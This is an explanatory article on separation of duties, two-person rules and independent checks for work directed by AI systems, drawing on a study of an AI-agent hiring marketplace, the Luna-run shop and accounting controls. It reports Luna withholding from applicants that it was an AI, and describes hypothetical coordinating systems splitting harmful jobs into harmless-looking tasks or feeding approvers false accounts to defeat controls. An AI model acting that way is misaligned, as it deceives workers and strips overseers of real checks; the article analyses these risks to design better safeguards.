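# Separation of Duties and Independent Verification When an AI System Directs Human Work

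## What these controls are and why AI-directed work needs them

Separation of duties divides sensitive work so that no one party can complete it alone, and independent verification requires someone other than the requester to check what the work is for. Banks, hospitals and armed forces use these controls to guard against fraud, error and sabotage. In those settings, a person normally assigns the work, and that person has colleagues who know them and a superior who can ask questions. Software built on large language models can now assign work too, by advertising a job, interviewing the applicants, sending them instructions and paying them.

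A coordinating system is an AI system that assigns, sequences or supervises work done by people. Its principal is the person or organisation it should be acting for. Workers are the people who do the work it assigns, whether as employees, contractors or gig workers. A task is the work given to one worker, and a job is all the tasks that together serve one purpose. A task usually comes with a stated purpose, which is the reason the coordinating system gives for it and may not be the real one.

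Workers can refuse a task that is plainly wrong, but they can't recognize a wrongful task that somebody has made to look ordinary. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes a series of online postings that offered people money to phone a public library, ask for its opening hours and send the answer to a web address. The caller might be helping to correct an online map, or helping someone find out when a building is empty. The instructions would be the same in both cases, so even a careful and honest worker couldn't tell which purpose the call served.

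Refusal is a weak safeguard even when a task does look wrong, because the requester can ask someone else. In the same study, a posting that sought people to create email accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and one that asked for help with one-time login passwords drew 79. Applying is not the same as doing the work, and some applicants may have barely read the text, but the requester may need only one of them. Suppose that 95 people in 100 would turn a task down, each deciding independently. The chance that 29 people in a row all decline is 0.95²⁹, or about 23%, so a requester who can reach 29 people finds a taker roughly three times in four. (Twenty-nine was the median number of applications per posting. The 95% is only an illustration.)

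### The six controls

None of the following depends on a worker who notices that something is off.

- Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive job so that no single party has all the powers needed to complete it. The clerk who adds a supplier to a firm's books, for example, cannot also approve payments to that supplier.
- A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in one action, and either of them can stop it. Both work on the same step, whereas separated duties put people on different steps.
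- Out-of-band confirmation means checking a request through a channel that the requester neither supplied nor controls, such as a phone number from the firm's own directory instead of the one in the message.
- A provenance log is a record, hard to alter unnoticed, of who requested, approved and did each task, and for what stated purpose.
- Whole-job review puts all the tasks of a job in front of a reviewer, a person who must approve before the work goes ahead, and asks what the tasks add up to.
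- Rotation of reviewers changes who reviews which job, preferably at random. It makes it harder to keep going back to an influenced reviewer, one who will approve a harmful request because of deception, pressure, habit or reward.

### A marketplace built for software that hires people

RentAHuman.ai opened in February 2026 as a site where AI agents could hire people. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions through other software. On 20 February, two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar, downloaded all 303 postings then publicly visible. The postings spanned 14 days and offered 12,049 places for workers, since one posting can ask for hundreds of people to do the same thing. The researchers treat them as a convenience sample from the site's launch weeks, not a census.

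Each poster on the site has an identifier that shows how they connected. Of the 303 postings, 204 came through the ordinary website, 52 through an API key (a credential that lets a program post directly), and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The last two, which the paper calls programmatic channels, account for 99 postings, or 32.7%.

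People may have directed some of the 99 postings, since a person can use an API key by hand or approve each step taken over an MCP connection. Still, there is good evidence of software at work. One MCP account put up 20 postings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and many titles were near-copies of one another. One set of postings told workers to submit their results to an address that points back to the poster's own machine, which makes sense for a program but not for a human reader. However, a short script written by a person would leave much the same traces as an AI agent making its own plans. The count can also miss software that posts through a web browser and passes for an ordinary visitor. So 99 is probably a minimum for automated posting, while the number of postings that an AI system decided on by itself remains unknown.

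The more important finding for workers is that the site's poster-type labels barely help them identify postings from programmatic channels. Of the 303 postings, 300 were labelled "human", including all 99 from programmatic channels. Two were labelled "other" and one "founder". A worker should therefore put the chance that a posting is programmatic at 32.7% before seeing the label and 33.0% (99 out of 300) after seeing "human". The paper is slightly inconsistent about an account called OmegaAI Bot, which it describes as labelled "other" but also lists among the programmatic accounts, though this puts at most two postings in doubt. Display names were no better, as one MCP account posted under three of them, including "Claude".

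One posting shows that the text of a task can leave its purpose unclear. An MCP account asked for someone to be at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink, and to hand it to a named man. Mehta and Deshkumar's two coders independently marked the posting as relevant to security, under reconnaissance and delivery. The legal scholar Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes what is evidently the same posting as an example of the site's jokes and experiments. Either reading could be right. Choosing between them requires knowing who sent the request and what else that party had asked for, and the worker could see neither.

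Mehta and Deshkumar distinguish three ways a harmful task could arise. A malicious person may use automation to recruit at scale, which they observed directly. An AI agent may go beyond what its principal wanted, for which they have only suggestive evidence. Or an outsider may hijack an agent through prompt injection, by planting text that the agent reads and follows as an instruction, though they saw no case of this. The choice of control depends on the cause, because a phone call to the principal will probably expose the problem if the agent has overstepped or been hijacked, but a malicious principal will lie to reassure the caller.

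The study is stronger evidence that the channel exists than that it has led to much harm. It shows that people will apply for work from a requester whose nature and aims they cannot check, but according to its table, requesters had filled under 1% of the places on offer. The study also includes a test of seven simple screening rules on the postings, which is relevant to whole-job review.

### Andon Market

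The marketplace involves brief contacts between strangers, whereas an AI system at a shop in San Francisco directs employees for months. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs told Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

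Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time staff. Luna then managed them through the messaging service Slack, where it could set tasks, ask for photographs of the shop and change the rota, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, which relays a Bloomberg report.

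Some applicants learned late that they were talking to an AI system. Good Morning America quotes Andon Labs' website as acknowledging that Luna disclosed this when asked directly but did not always lead with it. According to bzh.life, one candidate apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face because the camera was off, and Luna replied only then that it was an AI and had no face. In an explanation reproduced by The Next Web, Luna said it had left this out of the job advertisement because it would confuse candidates and probably put good ones off. Nobody had told Luna to deceive anyone, but it withheld a fact that would have made recruitment harder. A system recruiting people for a harmful job would have the same reason to do so.

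Andon Labs kept several powers for itself. People had to sign the lease, co-founder Lukas Petersson told USA Today in remarks carried by Moneywise. Company staff also approve significant purchases, according to the same article. The company, not Luna, legally employs everyone in the shop, with guaranteed pay. In its launch post, quoted in Fortune, it promised that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay. This is a form of separation of duties, since Luna can propose spending or a change of staff but cannot complete either by itself.

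The arrangement's most serious test was its first dismissal, which the company reported in August 2026. An employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and given warnings and extra training, but the policy then dropped out of its working memory and the lateness continued. People at Andon Labs stepped in, told Luna to look up its own rules and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* adds that Luna first proposed a formal warning and only later recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

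The Next Web credits this employment structure for much of the shop's safety, and that seems right. But the dismissal is weaker evidence for independent review than it looks, because the company that reviewed the recommendation had also prompted it by asking a question to which dismissal was one obvious answer. Andon Labs also runs the shop to study it, and the founders write that they monitor every interaction. An ordinary employer who installs such a system to save on managers will not monitor it that closely.

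Workers can catch an AI manager's mistakes when they know enough about the work to recognize them. At a second Andon Labs business, a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas also displayed the strangest orders on a shelf (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quoting the company's own post). These workers were willing to contradict their manager, though experiments are needed to show how far people in general obey an AI supervisor. They caught the mistake because they knew what was in the kitchen. A well-chosen task in a harmful job would contain no mistake for workers to catch.

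### The worker as innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who unknowingly do harm on someone else's behalf, and Krook applies that law, drawing mostly on English cases, to AI systems that hire people. A serious offence generally requires both an act and a guilty mind. A person who performs the act without knowing what it serves lacks the guilty mind, so the law treats them as an innocent agent, and whoever used them is guilty as the perpetrator.

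His oldest illustration is the case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, although it was his wife who had handed over the apple. She did not know it was poisoned and was not convicted.

Krook argues that a coordinating system can produce innocent agents just by breaking a goal into parts. He imagines a planned attack on a sports event in which different people buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where the event takes place and buy tickets. Each task is legal, and a person given only one has no way of knowing about the others. Krook relies on a 1950 judgment, *Johnson v. Youden*, under which a worker who helps with a crime is liable as an accessory only if they know at least its "essential matters". In all five of his scenarios,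 which range from an agent that misreads a lawful instruction to a chain of agents that hire one another, the worker's liability depends on what the worker knew.

This protection is limited. Someone who suspects a crime and decides not to ask questions may count as wilfully ignorant, and Krook thinks this could meet the requirement of a guilty mind. He also expects that courts may start to require reasonable care from people who take tasks from AI agents. A worker who agreed to receive a very large transfer of money without asking any questions, for example, would not have taken reasonable care.

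In the old cases, guilt passed up from the wife to Saunders. When an AI system coordinates the work, there may be nobody to hold guilty. The software has no legal personality and, in law, no mind. Its developer did not foresee the crime, and its principal may have asked for something lawful. Krook counts 20 combinations of party and scenario and finds clear liability in only one, the user who sets out to commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine there is none. This tally somewhat overstates the gap, because five of the nine are the AI agent itself, counted once per scenario. His scenarios are also hypothetical, and he cites no ruling on a worker hired by an AI agent. But the central point about workers does not depend on the tally. Workers who do not know about a crime are excused in court, and the same ignorance means they cannot act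 as a safeguard against it or be deterred by the threat of punishment.

The rule on wilful ignorance does give workers a reason to want better controls. A worker with a vague suspicion can currently either give up the pay or carry on and hope nothing is wrong. Being able to check the purpose of the work with someone other than the coordinating system would give the worker a third option and presumably a stronger legal position.

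Krook doubts that human review can be very effective. Agents take so many actions that approving each one would make the work extremely slow. It is also hard to say in advance which actions are critical, because sending an email is routine unless it contains company secrets. And people who supervise automated systems tend to start trusting them. These objections are strong against approving every action, but weaker against controls that apply once per job, or only to jobs that involve money, dangerous materials or access to a building, although someone then has to decide what counts as one job.

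### Five powers of a coordinating system

AI-directed work is hard to check because one party may control many parts of it at once. A human manager who wanted to misuse staff would usually have to work around a personnel department, a finance office and colleagues who talk to each other. A coordinating system, by contrast, may decide how to split the job, what purpose to state, whom to choose, which channels to use and what to record. Each of the six controls takes one of these decisions away from the system.

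| Power | How it appears in the two cases | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| How to split the job | The calls to the library went out as separate postings, each harmless to read | Separation of duties: the organisation draws the lines between roles in advance |
| What purpose to state | Workers on RentAHuman.ai saw their immediate instructions and not the aim behind them | Whole-job review: a reviewer judges what the tasks add up to |
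| Whom to choose | Luna interviewed and selected its own staff | Two-person rule and rotation: someone else names the second person or the reviewer |
| Which channels to use | Luna gave its staff their instructions through Slack | Out-of-band confirmation: the worker or reviewer uses a channel from another source |
| What to record | One marketplace account used three names, and Luna lost track of its own attendance policy | Provenance log: a separate system keeps the record |

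A coordinating system can regain a power that a control was meant to remove. It still states the job's purpose if it writes the summary a reviewer uses to judge the whole job, and it still chooses the people if it proposes the second person for a two-person rule. Andon Labs had taken away Luna's authority over purchases and dismissals, but the recommendation its staff reviewed in August was based on a policy Luna had written and warnings Luna had issued.

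## Dividing duties so that no single party can complete a harmful job

Andon Labs let Luna propose purchases and dismissals but kept the final step for its own staff. Businesses divided work like this long before computers. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives the typical example of a firm paying a bill, where a clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a second clerk issues the cheque. A thief among the three would need the other two as accomplices, although the division doesn't make any of them more honest or observant.

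### Clark and Wilson's model

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this practice into a model for computer systems. They argued that earlier work on data security had concentrated on keeping secrets, as the armed forces wanted, and had neglected businesses' need for records they can trust. Their model lets users change important data only through approved programs, which keep the records consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping matches every debit with a credit. The model also requires a log of every operation and requires different people to carry out different parts of an operation.

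Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, describe Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase in four steps: placing and recording the order, checking the invoice against the order, checking the goods against the invoice, and authorising payment. A firm might let the person who places the order also record the invoice, as long as the purchase involves at least three people and nobody both orders and authorises payment.

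Dividing duties makes theft harder and also ties the records to the physical world. A computer can check that its records agree with one another, but it usually can't check whether a crate is in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson addressed this by having different people carry out the parts of each operation. If one person records the order and another counts the goods, a false entry by either will probably conflict with the other's entry. This works only if each person bases their entry on something they observed. If a warehouse worker ticks "received" because she read in a message that the goods had come, the firm has two entries but no observation of the goods.

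In October 1987, 38 computer security specialists met at Bentley College in Massachusetts to test the model. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) records that one working group considered a separation adequate when no one acting alone can instigate a harmful action. This standard is demanding for a coordinating system, which may be able to start a job it cannot finish.

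The group also ranked separations by strength. It rated separation strongest when the work was spread over many people whose motives and abilities differed as much as possible, and weakest when two people typed in the same data. It considered separation weaker still if one "person or process" indirectly gained control of two separated duties. Its suggested improvements included random assignment, regular rotation and a limit on the value of the assets any one worker could reach.

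The group also suggests breaking duties into smaller pieces and giving them to more people. This can backfire when an AI system divides the work, because splitting it up hides the plan. In Krook's imagined attack on a sports event, people carry out separate errands, but none of them can stop the attack by refusing because anyone who refuses can be replaced. Separation of duties protects only if each party holds a power that the job requires and has enough information to decide whether to use it.

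It is hard to say how much protection a given division of duties provides. The workshop had a ranking of strength but no way to measure it, and recommended research to develop a measure. It also recommended a method for testing the model against known losses.

### Fixed by role or fixed for each transaction

Under static separation, a person's role determines which steps they may perform, so a clerk who prepares vouchers never issues cheques. Under dynamic separation, the limit applies to one transaction at a time. In Sandhu's example, a clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may not issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared.

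Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation was so difficult to build that it should be optional at most. Sandhu disagreed and proposed copying the paper form, which carries the signatures of everyone who has handled it. His electronic voucher starts with a list of steps in which a clerk prepares the voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque. When Tom prepares the voucher, the software records his name in the first step, and when Dick approves it, his name is added to the second. If Tom then tries to issue the cheque, the software blocks him because he has already acted on that voucher. With paper, the firm had to rely on employees to reject improper vouchers.

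Static separation can fail when people change roles. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who places an order while he has permission to order goods. His employer then replaces that permission with the right to authorise payments. Bob never holds both permissions at once, yet he can now authorise payment for his own order. The employer can prevent this by clearing unfinished orders before changing anyone's permissions, or by keeping a history of who did what on each order.

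Some access-control software stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. This rule resembles dynamic separation but doesn't enforce it because, as Li and colleagues point out, the user can end the session, start another in the second role and finish the job alone. An AI agent can do this in moments, so a firm that relies on the session rule has not separated the agent's duties.

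Dynamic separation also depends on who decides what counts as one transaction. Suppose a coordinating system splits a payment into vouchers A and B, then has Tom prepare A and issue B while Harry prepares B and issues A. Neither clerk prepares and issues the same voucher, but each does both jobs for the same payment. Sandhu closes a similar gap by linking related records, so that a supervisor who opened an account can't approve cheques for it. A firm could likewise apply the rule to the whole purchase, provided that the firm, not the coordinating system, decides which vouchers belong together.

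### The formal condition

Li and colleagues turn static separation into a condition that a computer can check. Suppose a job needs the permissions p₁ to pₙ, and the organisation wants it to take at least k people, where k is more than 1 and no more than n. The arrangement is safe if no k−1 users together hold all the permissions. Writing perms(u) for the permissions of user u, every choice of k−1 users must satisfy:

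perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

In one example, Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can place orders and process invoices. Neither can complete a purchase alone, so the arrangement is safe if the policy requires at least two people (k = 2). It is unsafe if the policy requires at least three (k = 3), because Alice and Bob together hold all four permissions.

If someone names a group that breaks the condition, anyone can confirm it quickly by combining the members' permissions. Showing that no such group exists is much harder, because it may require checking every possible group. In the same way, showing that no three employees of a large firm speak 20 given languages between them may require checking every trio.

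Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete. It is among the hardest yes-or-no questions for which a "no" has a short proof (here, the names of the people who break the condition). Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Checking that no group of fewer than k people can complete a job gets harder as k grows. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users. For k = 2, a program would check each user once, which is easy, so an organisation that needs only two parties for each job can ignore the problem. For k = 3, the program might have to check about 800 million pairs, and for k = 4, about 10.7 trillion groups of three. These are upper limits, since a well-designed program would skip anyone who held none of the relevant permissions.

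Many systems don't check the condition directly. Instead, they declare certain roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can be both a buyer and a payer. Software can easily check whether staff comply with this rule, but checking whether the rule achieves its aim is coNP-complete, even for k = 2. The rule can fail because a permission can reach people through several roles. If quality inspectors also have the right to pay, a buyer who is also an inspector can order and pay without breaking the rule. Li and colleagues add that, in practice, standard logic-solving programs can efficiently check whether most such rules achieve their aim.

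For AI-directed work, one of the model's simplifying assumptions is a bigger problem than the computing time. Li and colleagues treat permissions as unrelated, so holding one never gives a party another. That is reasonable for a database, but it poorly describes an office where the party that requests a purchase also tells everyone else how to handle it.

### A purchase with five permissions

Suppose a small engineering firm divides each purchase into five permissions: request, approve, receive, pay and reconcile. Reconciling means comparing the firm's payments with its bank statement. The firm sets k = 2, so no single party may hold all five permissions. It meets this condition by giving each permission to a different party.

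With k = 2 for the full list, however, one person could still hold the first four permissions and leave only reconciliation to a colleague. The first person could invent a supplier and pay it, and the colleague wouldn't discover the loss until the end of the month. The firm therefore needs a second condition for the shorter list of permissions that a thief would use, which is request, approve and pay if the payment software doesn't require a delivery record. The firm sets k = 2 for these three as well, and its five-way division meets both conditions.

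Now the firm gives the "request" permission to a coordinating system that also directs the staff. The system tells the works manager that stocks of a part are low and that the price is within budget, so he approves the order. It tells the bookkeeper that the manager has approved the order and that the parts have arrived, so she pays. The system still holds only one permission, and both conditions are still formally met. But if the supplier is fake, neither the manager nor the bookkeeper will stop the payment, because both are relying on information from the system they are supposed to check.

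The condition needs an extra rule to cover this case. The one proposed here is this reference's own extension and doesn't come from Li and colleagues: count a permission as the system's own whenever its holder acts on the system's word alone. In symbols, for a coordinating system S:

effective(S) = perms(S) ∪ {p : some holder of p acts on S's word alone}

The organisation then applies the original test with effective(S) in place of perms(S).

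| Permission | Holder | What the holder relies on | Counts as the system's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Coordinating system | Its own decision | Yes |
| Approve | Works manager | The system's message about stock and budget | Yes |
| Receive | Storekeeper | The goods in front of him | No |
| Pay | Bookkeeper | The system's message about approval and delivery | Yes |
| Reconcile | Outside accountant | A statement direct from the bank | No |

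The system now counts as holding the request, approve and pay permissions, so the arrangement fails the second condition. It still passes the first because two of the five permissions remain independent. This fits the facts, since the accountant will probably find the false payment, but only after the money has gone.

The firm can fix this without hiring anyone. The manager could look at the shelf before approving an order, or the bookkeeper could refuse to pay until the storekeeper hands her a signed delivery note. Either change takes one permission away from the system, which is enough when k = 2.

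The duties to divide depend on the harm. If the goods themselves are dangerous, as with a toxic chemical, the job also requires someone to receive them. A storekeeper who hands a sealed drum to a courier because the system told him to has also let the system decide who receives it.

The rule uses the phrase "some holder" because the system may be able to choose whom to ask. If three managers can approve an order and only one of them approves without checking, the system can send every doubtful order to that manager. The firm should treat approval as a duty the system holds unless all three managers check orders before approving them, or someone other than the system decides which manager gets each order.

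A person who holds one of the divided duties checks the system's account independently only if they use evidence that the system neither supplied nor could change, and that would look different if the account were false. The stock on the shelf meets this standard, but a dashboard that the system fills in does not. An approver who has doubts but gives in to pressure should also count as relying on the system's account, because the doubts did not affect the outcome.

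The rule should apply to human managers too. A finance director who can push a payment through by instructing both clerks defeats the separation just as thoroughly as a coordinating system would. The problem is more pressing for the system only because directing everyone involved may be its normal job.

A more serious difficulty is that staff can rely on the system to different degrees. Suppose the bookkeeper checks one payment in ten, chosen at random. She will eventually catch a long series of false payments, but a system that needs only one large false payment has a 90% chance of getting it through. So the firm should apply the rule separately to each kind of transaction, and treat her approval of large payments as independent only if she checks every one. The firm also has to find out how its staff actually work, because a list of permissions won't show what they check.

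Requiring a certain number of people doesn't ensure that any of them is suited to the job. *Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005) introduces a notation for specifying what kinds of people are needed as well as how many, such as a manager and two clerks, all different people. The notation treats a role as a named set of people, so an organisation could define a role for people who take no instructions from the coordinating system and require one of them in every sensitive job.

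### Several agents can be one party

The formal condition counts users, so an organisation that gives every software agent its own account may count each agent as a separate user. If one agent could request payments, another approve them and a third pay them, the arrangement would pass even for k = 3, because no two agents hold all three permissions. But if one orchestrator, a program that assigns work to other agents, writes the instructions for all three, a single false statement from it could cause a payment to be requested, approved and paid.

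An organisation should therefore treat all the agents under one operator or orchestrator as one party. Before applying the test, it should pool their permissions and add those of any people who act on what any of those agents tells them. A similar rule from the 1987 workshop let human users have several identifiers, but only one in each domain. Different names don't prove that parties are separate, as Mehta and Deshkumar's marketplace account with three display names shows. Agents from different operators may still make the same mistakes if they run on the same model, so separate control is necessary for independence but doesn't guarantee it.

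### What COSO recommends

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations. Companies use its 2013 framework more than any other to evaluate their controls over financial reporting, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). On 23 February 2026, COSO published guidance on applying that framework to generative AI.

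COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) treats the standard advice on dividing duties in business software as still necessary but doesn't repeat it. Its main addition is that whoever can change an AI system's settings should not also approve or review its outputs. In one example, an agent matches transactions and posts them automatically when its confidence is above a set threshold. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a log entry and a check of sample transactions afterwards.

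Dividing control over an AI system's settings resembles what Sandhu proposed for automated payments in 1990. Some people argued that a single program could prepare, approve and issue a cheque, provided that its programmer didn't also use it in production. Sandhu wanted three separate programs, with no programmer able to modify all three. His proposal suits software that follows fixed rules, and the 1987 workshop also assumed that programs were far more predictable than people. COSO, by contrast, treats generative AI as unpredictable because its outputs vary and can be confidently wrong. Dividing control over the settings is still worthwhile because it stops one employee from rigging the system, but it can't prevent the system from making a harmful request that nobody configured.

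COSO also warns that when agents coordinate work in several steps, including opening tasks, assigning them to people and escalating problems, the rules for routing that work can create conflicts between duties. For instance, an agent might send a voucher for approval to the person who prepared it, which would remove the separation of duties for that voucher without changing anyone's permissions.

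COSO recommends several precautions against this:

- Staff should simulate changes to the routing before they go live, and write down the expected routing so that departures from it stand out.
- Several people should approve any change to the configuration.
- The software should show users why it sent work to a particular person.
- The organisation should audit where work actually went and count the conflicts between duties.

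In COSO's illustration, an agent sent internal audit working papers to a junior employee because someone had filled in the "expertise" field incorrectly. The person responsible for the process then required a second check before the agent could route high-risk papers.

These precautions mostly address who receives the work rather than what the agent tells them. In the purchasing example, every message went to the right person, so a routing audit would have found no conflict, even though the manager and the bookkeeper were both acting on false information.

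COSO comes closer to addressing that problem when it defines "reliance" on AI in financial reporting. In its example of reliance, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and managers approve the posting using only the AI output. In its example without reliance, a staff member repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items before approving the posting. This distinction is similar to the one in the extension above, under which the managers' approval in the first example would count as the AI system's own.

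The two reach different conclusions. COSO permits reliance if the organisation keeps stronger evidence, including the prompt, the configuration and the model version, and can explain how it chose its samples. This is sensible for ordinary accounting errors, which a later review can correct. It protects less well against a system that gives a false reason for a single harmful task, because the evidence may only help to explain the harm afterwards. COSO's advice also rests on professional judgment. Its short cases come from unnamed organisations and don't report how often duty conflicts occurred before and after the controls were introduced.

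### When there are too few people

A small organisation that can't spare five people for a purchase can still separate duties. With k = 2, two people can share the five permissions, provided that neither can request, approve and pay alone. Dynamic separation is more flexible, because people can swap roles from one transaction to the next. Sandhu lets a supervisor prepare a voucher when a clerk is absent, as long as someone else approves it.

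Sandhu allows too much flexibility for AI-directed work in one respect. If a supervisor has prepared a voucher and nobody else is available to approve it, Sandhu would let a returning clerk take over responsibility for the preparation so that the supervisor can approve the voucher. The clerk might redo the work, but Sandhu also allows the firm simply to change the name on the record. That may be tolerable among colleagues who know each other, but a coordinating system could do the same to put a second name on work that only one person has seen. The clerk should therefore prepare the voucher again.

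Even a one-person business has two parties once it adds a coordinating AI system. The system can request a purchase and the owner can approve it, which satisfies separation of duties if the owner independently checks that the purchase is needed. This prevents the system from completing a purchase alone, though the owner could still commit fraud. The owner also has little time for these checks, having presumably bought the system to avoid checking everything.

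Compensating controls limit or reveal the harm when an organisation can't fully divide the duties. The owner might cap what the system can spend, receive statements directly from the bank, or pay an outside accountant to reconcile the books. The 1987 workshop's advice to reduce the value within one worker's reach supports the cap, and COSO's example of repeating a sample of the work supports the outside check. Deloitte advises companies to match the amount of human review, approval and division of duties to the risk of each use.

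A cap has to cover total spending, because a coordinating system can split a large payment into small ones. A limit of £500 per payment would still let it spend £10,000 in 20 payments, while a total limit of £2,000 a month keeps the monthly loss to that amount however the system divides the payments.

Bank statements and reconciliation reveal a loss only after it has happened. That may be acceptable for a few hundred pounds, but not for a job involving toxic chemicals or access to someone's home. For such jobs, a small organisation should find an independent person, from outside if necessary, before the work begins. If it can't find one, it shouldn't let a coordinating system run the job.

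## The two-person rule and the evidence on double checking

Separation of duties leaves each step of a job to one person. That is fine for most steps, because someone later in the process can usually correct a mistake. But if a storekeeper hands a drum of toxic chemical to the wrong courier, nobody later in the process can get it back. A two-person rule suits steps like this, because either person can stop the action before it happens.

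Armed forces, airlines, hospitals and banks all have versions of the two-person rule, and some are much easier to get around than others. In a missile launch centre, one person physically can't do the job, but a nurse on a hospital ward can often act without a colleague because only a written procedure requires one.

### Launching a Minuteman missile

Crews of two officers control the US Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missiles. When a launch order arrives, they have to work through several steps together:

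1. The officers open a safe that holds the Sealed Authenticators, special envelopes with verification codes inside. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one of them.
2. Both officers compare the code in the order with the code in the envelope, and both must agree that the order is valid.
3. Each officer puts a launch key into a slot on the control panel, and they turn the two keys at the same moment. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.
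4. A crew in another launch control centre verifies the code and turns its own two keys.

A launch therefore takes four people, four locks and four keys. An officer with doubts can stop it by withholding their key, without having to persuade or overpower anyone.

On a submarine, the commanding officer and the executive officer must both agree that a launch order is valid, and the weapons officer must confirm it. A second key doesn't help if the whole crew conspires, so some of the launch keys are also kept in safes whose combinations nobody on board knows. Higher command sends the combination only as part of a launch order.

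The Air Force's two-person concept also requires both people to know the task and each to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. It applies in areas the military calls no-lone zones, which nobody may enter alone. A second person who couldn't tell a right code from a wrong one could still withhold their key, but would have no good basis for deciding when to do so.

### Harold Hering's question

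In late 1973, while training as a Minuteman crew member at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The Air Force removed him from training and discharged him in 1975 for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. It told a board of inquiry that an officer who carries out a launch order does not need to know whether the order is lawful, and Hering replied that he did need to know because he was a human being.

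Comparing codes shows that an order is authentic, that is, from someone entitled to give it. Hering wanted to know whether the order was right, which the procedure does not test. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who publicised the case, pointed out that the safeguards verify the president's identity but not the president's sanity. The two-person rule applies to the crews, but the president can order a launch alone, so four officers could follow every step correctly and still carry out a deranged order.

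The Air Force had a serious argument. A launch crew has little time and almost no information about the war it is joining, and a threat of retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy expects crews to obey. General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had always been willing to turn the key only under certain conditions. Hering denied this and said he would have obeyed, though with a troubled conscience.

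The Air Force's argument mostly fails for work under a coordinating system. A warehouse can usually wait an hour, staff can phone the principal, and nobody's safety depends on their obeying at once. Yet a firm could easily copy the Minuteman check by accident. If two employees each confirm that an instruction came from the firm's own system, through the right account and with the right reference number, they have established only that it is authentic. The instruction would also pass if the system had misread what its principal wanted or an outsider had hijacked the system, because it would still come from the system. The employees also have to ask whether the action itself is right, and they need evidence about its purpose and consequences to answer.

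### A second person in the cockpit

In March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Within days, many aviation authorities and airlines began requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, as the United States already did. A member of the cabin crew came in whenever one of the pilots stepped out. Some authorities later changed the requirement to a recommendation, and by 2017 Germanwings and other German airlines had dropped the practice.

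Accident records can't show whether the rule worked. Pilots crash airliners on purpose so rarely that two years without such a crash would have been likely with or without it. But the design is plainly weaker than the one in the launch centre. A pilot can start a descent without a flight attendant's help, so the attendant can't prevent it just by refusing to take part. She would have to notice that something was wrong and then act against someone who knows the aircraft far better. She would probably also fail the Air Force's test, since her training doesn't equip her to spot a wrong autopilot setting.

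She might still have made a difference in 2015 by opening the door to the captain, and some pilots might not act in front of a witness. But the rule also means that more people enter the cockpit and its door opens more often. Airlines and regulators understandably disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed these risks.

An employer could unintentionally put a worker in the flight attendant's position. Suppose a coordinating system sends a technician to change the locks at a customer's house, and the employer sends a trainee along as the required second person. The technician can finish the work without the trainee, who may not know whether the customer asked for the change. The trainee has some value as a witness, but either worker should be able to stop the job, and in practice the trainee can't.

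### What hospitals have found

Hospital staff routinely double-check medicines, so researchers have been able to count errors with and without a second person. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, defines the practice as two nurses verifying key details of the patient and the medicine before one of them gives the medicine. Hospitals commonly require this for selected high-risk medicines.

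The evidence that double checking prevents errors is thin. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* reports that a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found double checking, as nurses carry it out, ineffective at reducing errors in giving medicines. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes what appears to be the same review more cautiously, as finding insufficient evidence that double checking is associated with lower error rates than single checking. The cautious version is easier to defend because most of the studies that compared the two practices either didn't define an independent double check or didn't examine how closely nurses followed the procedure, so they may have measured checks that often didn't take place.

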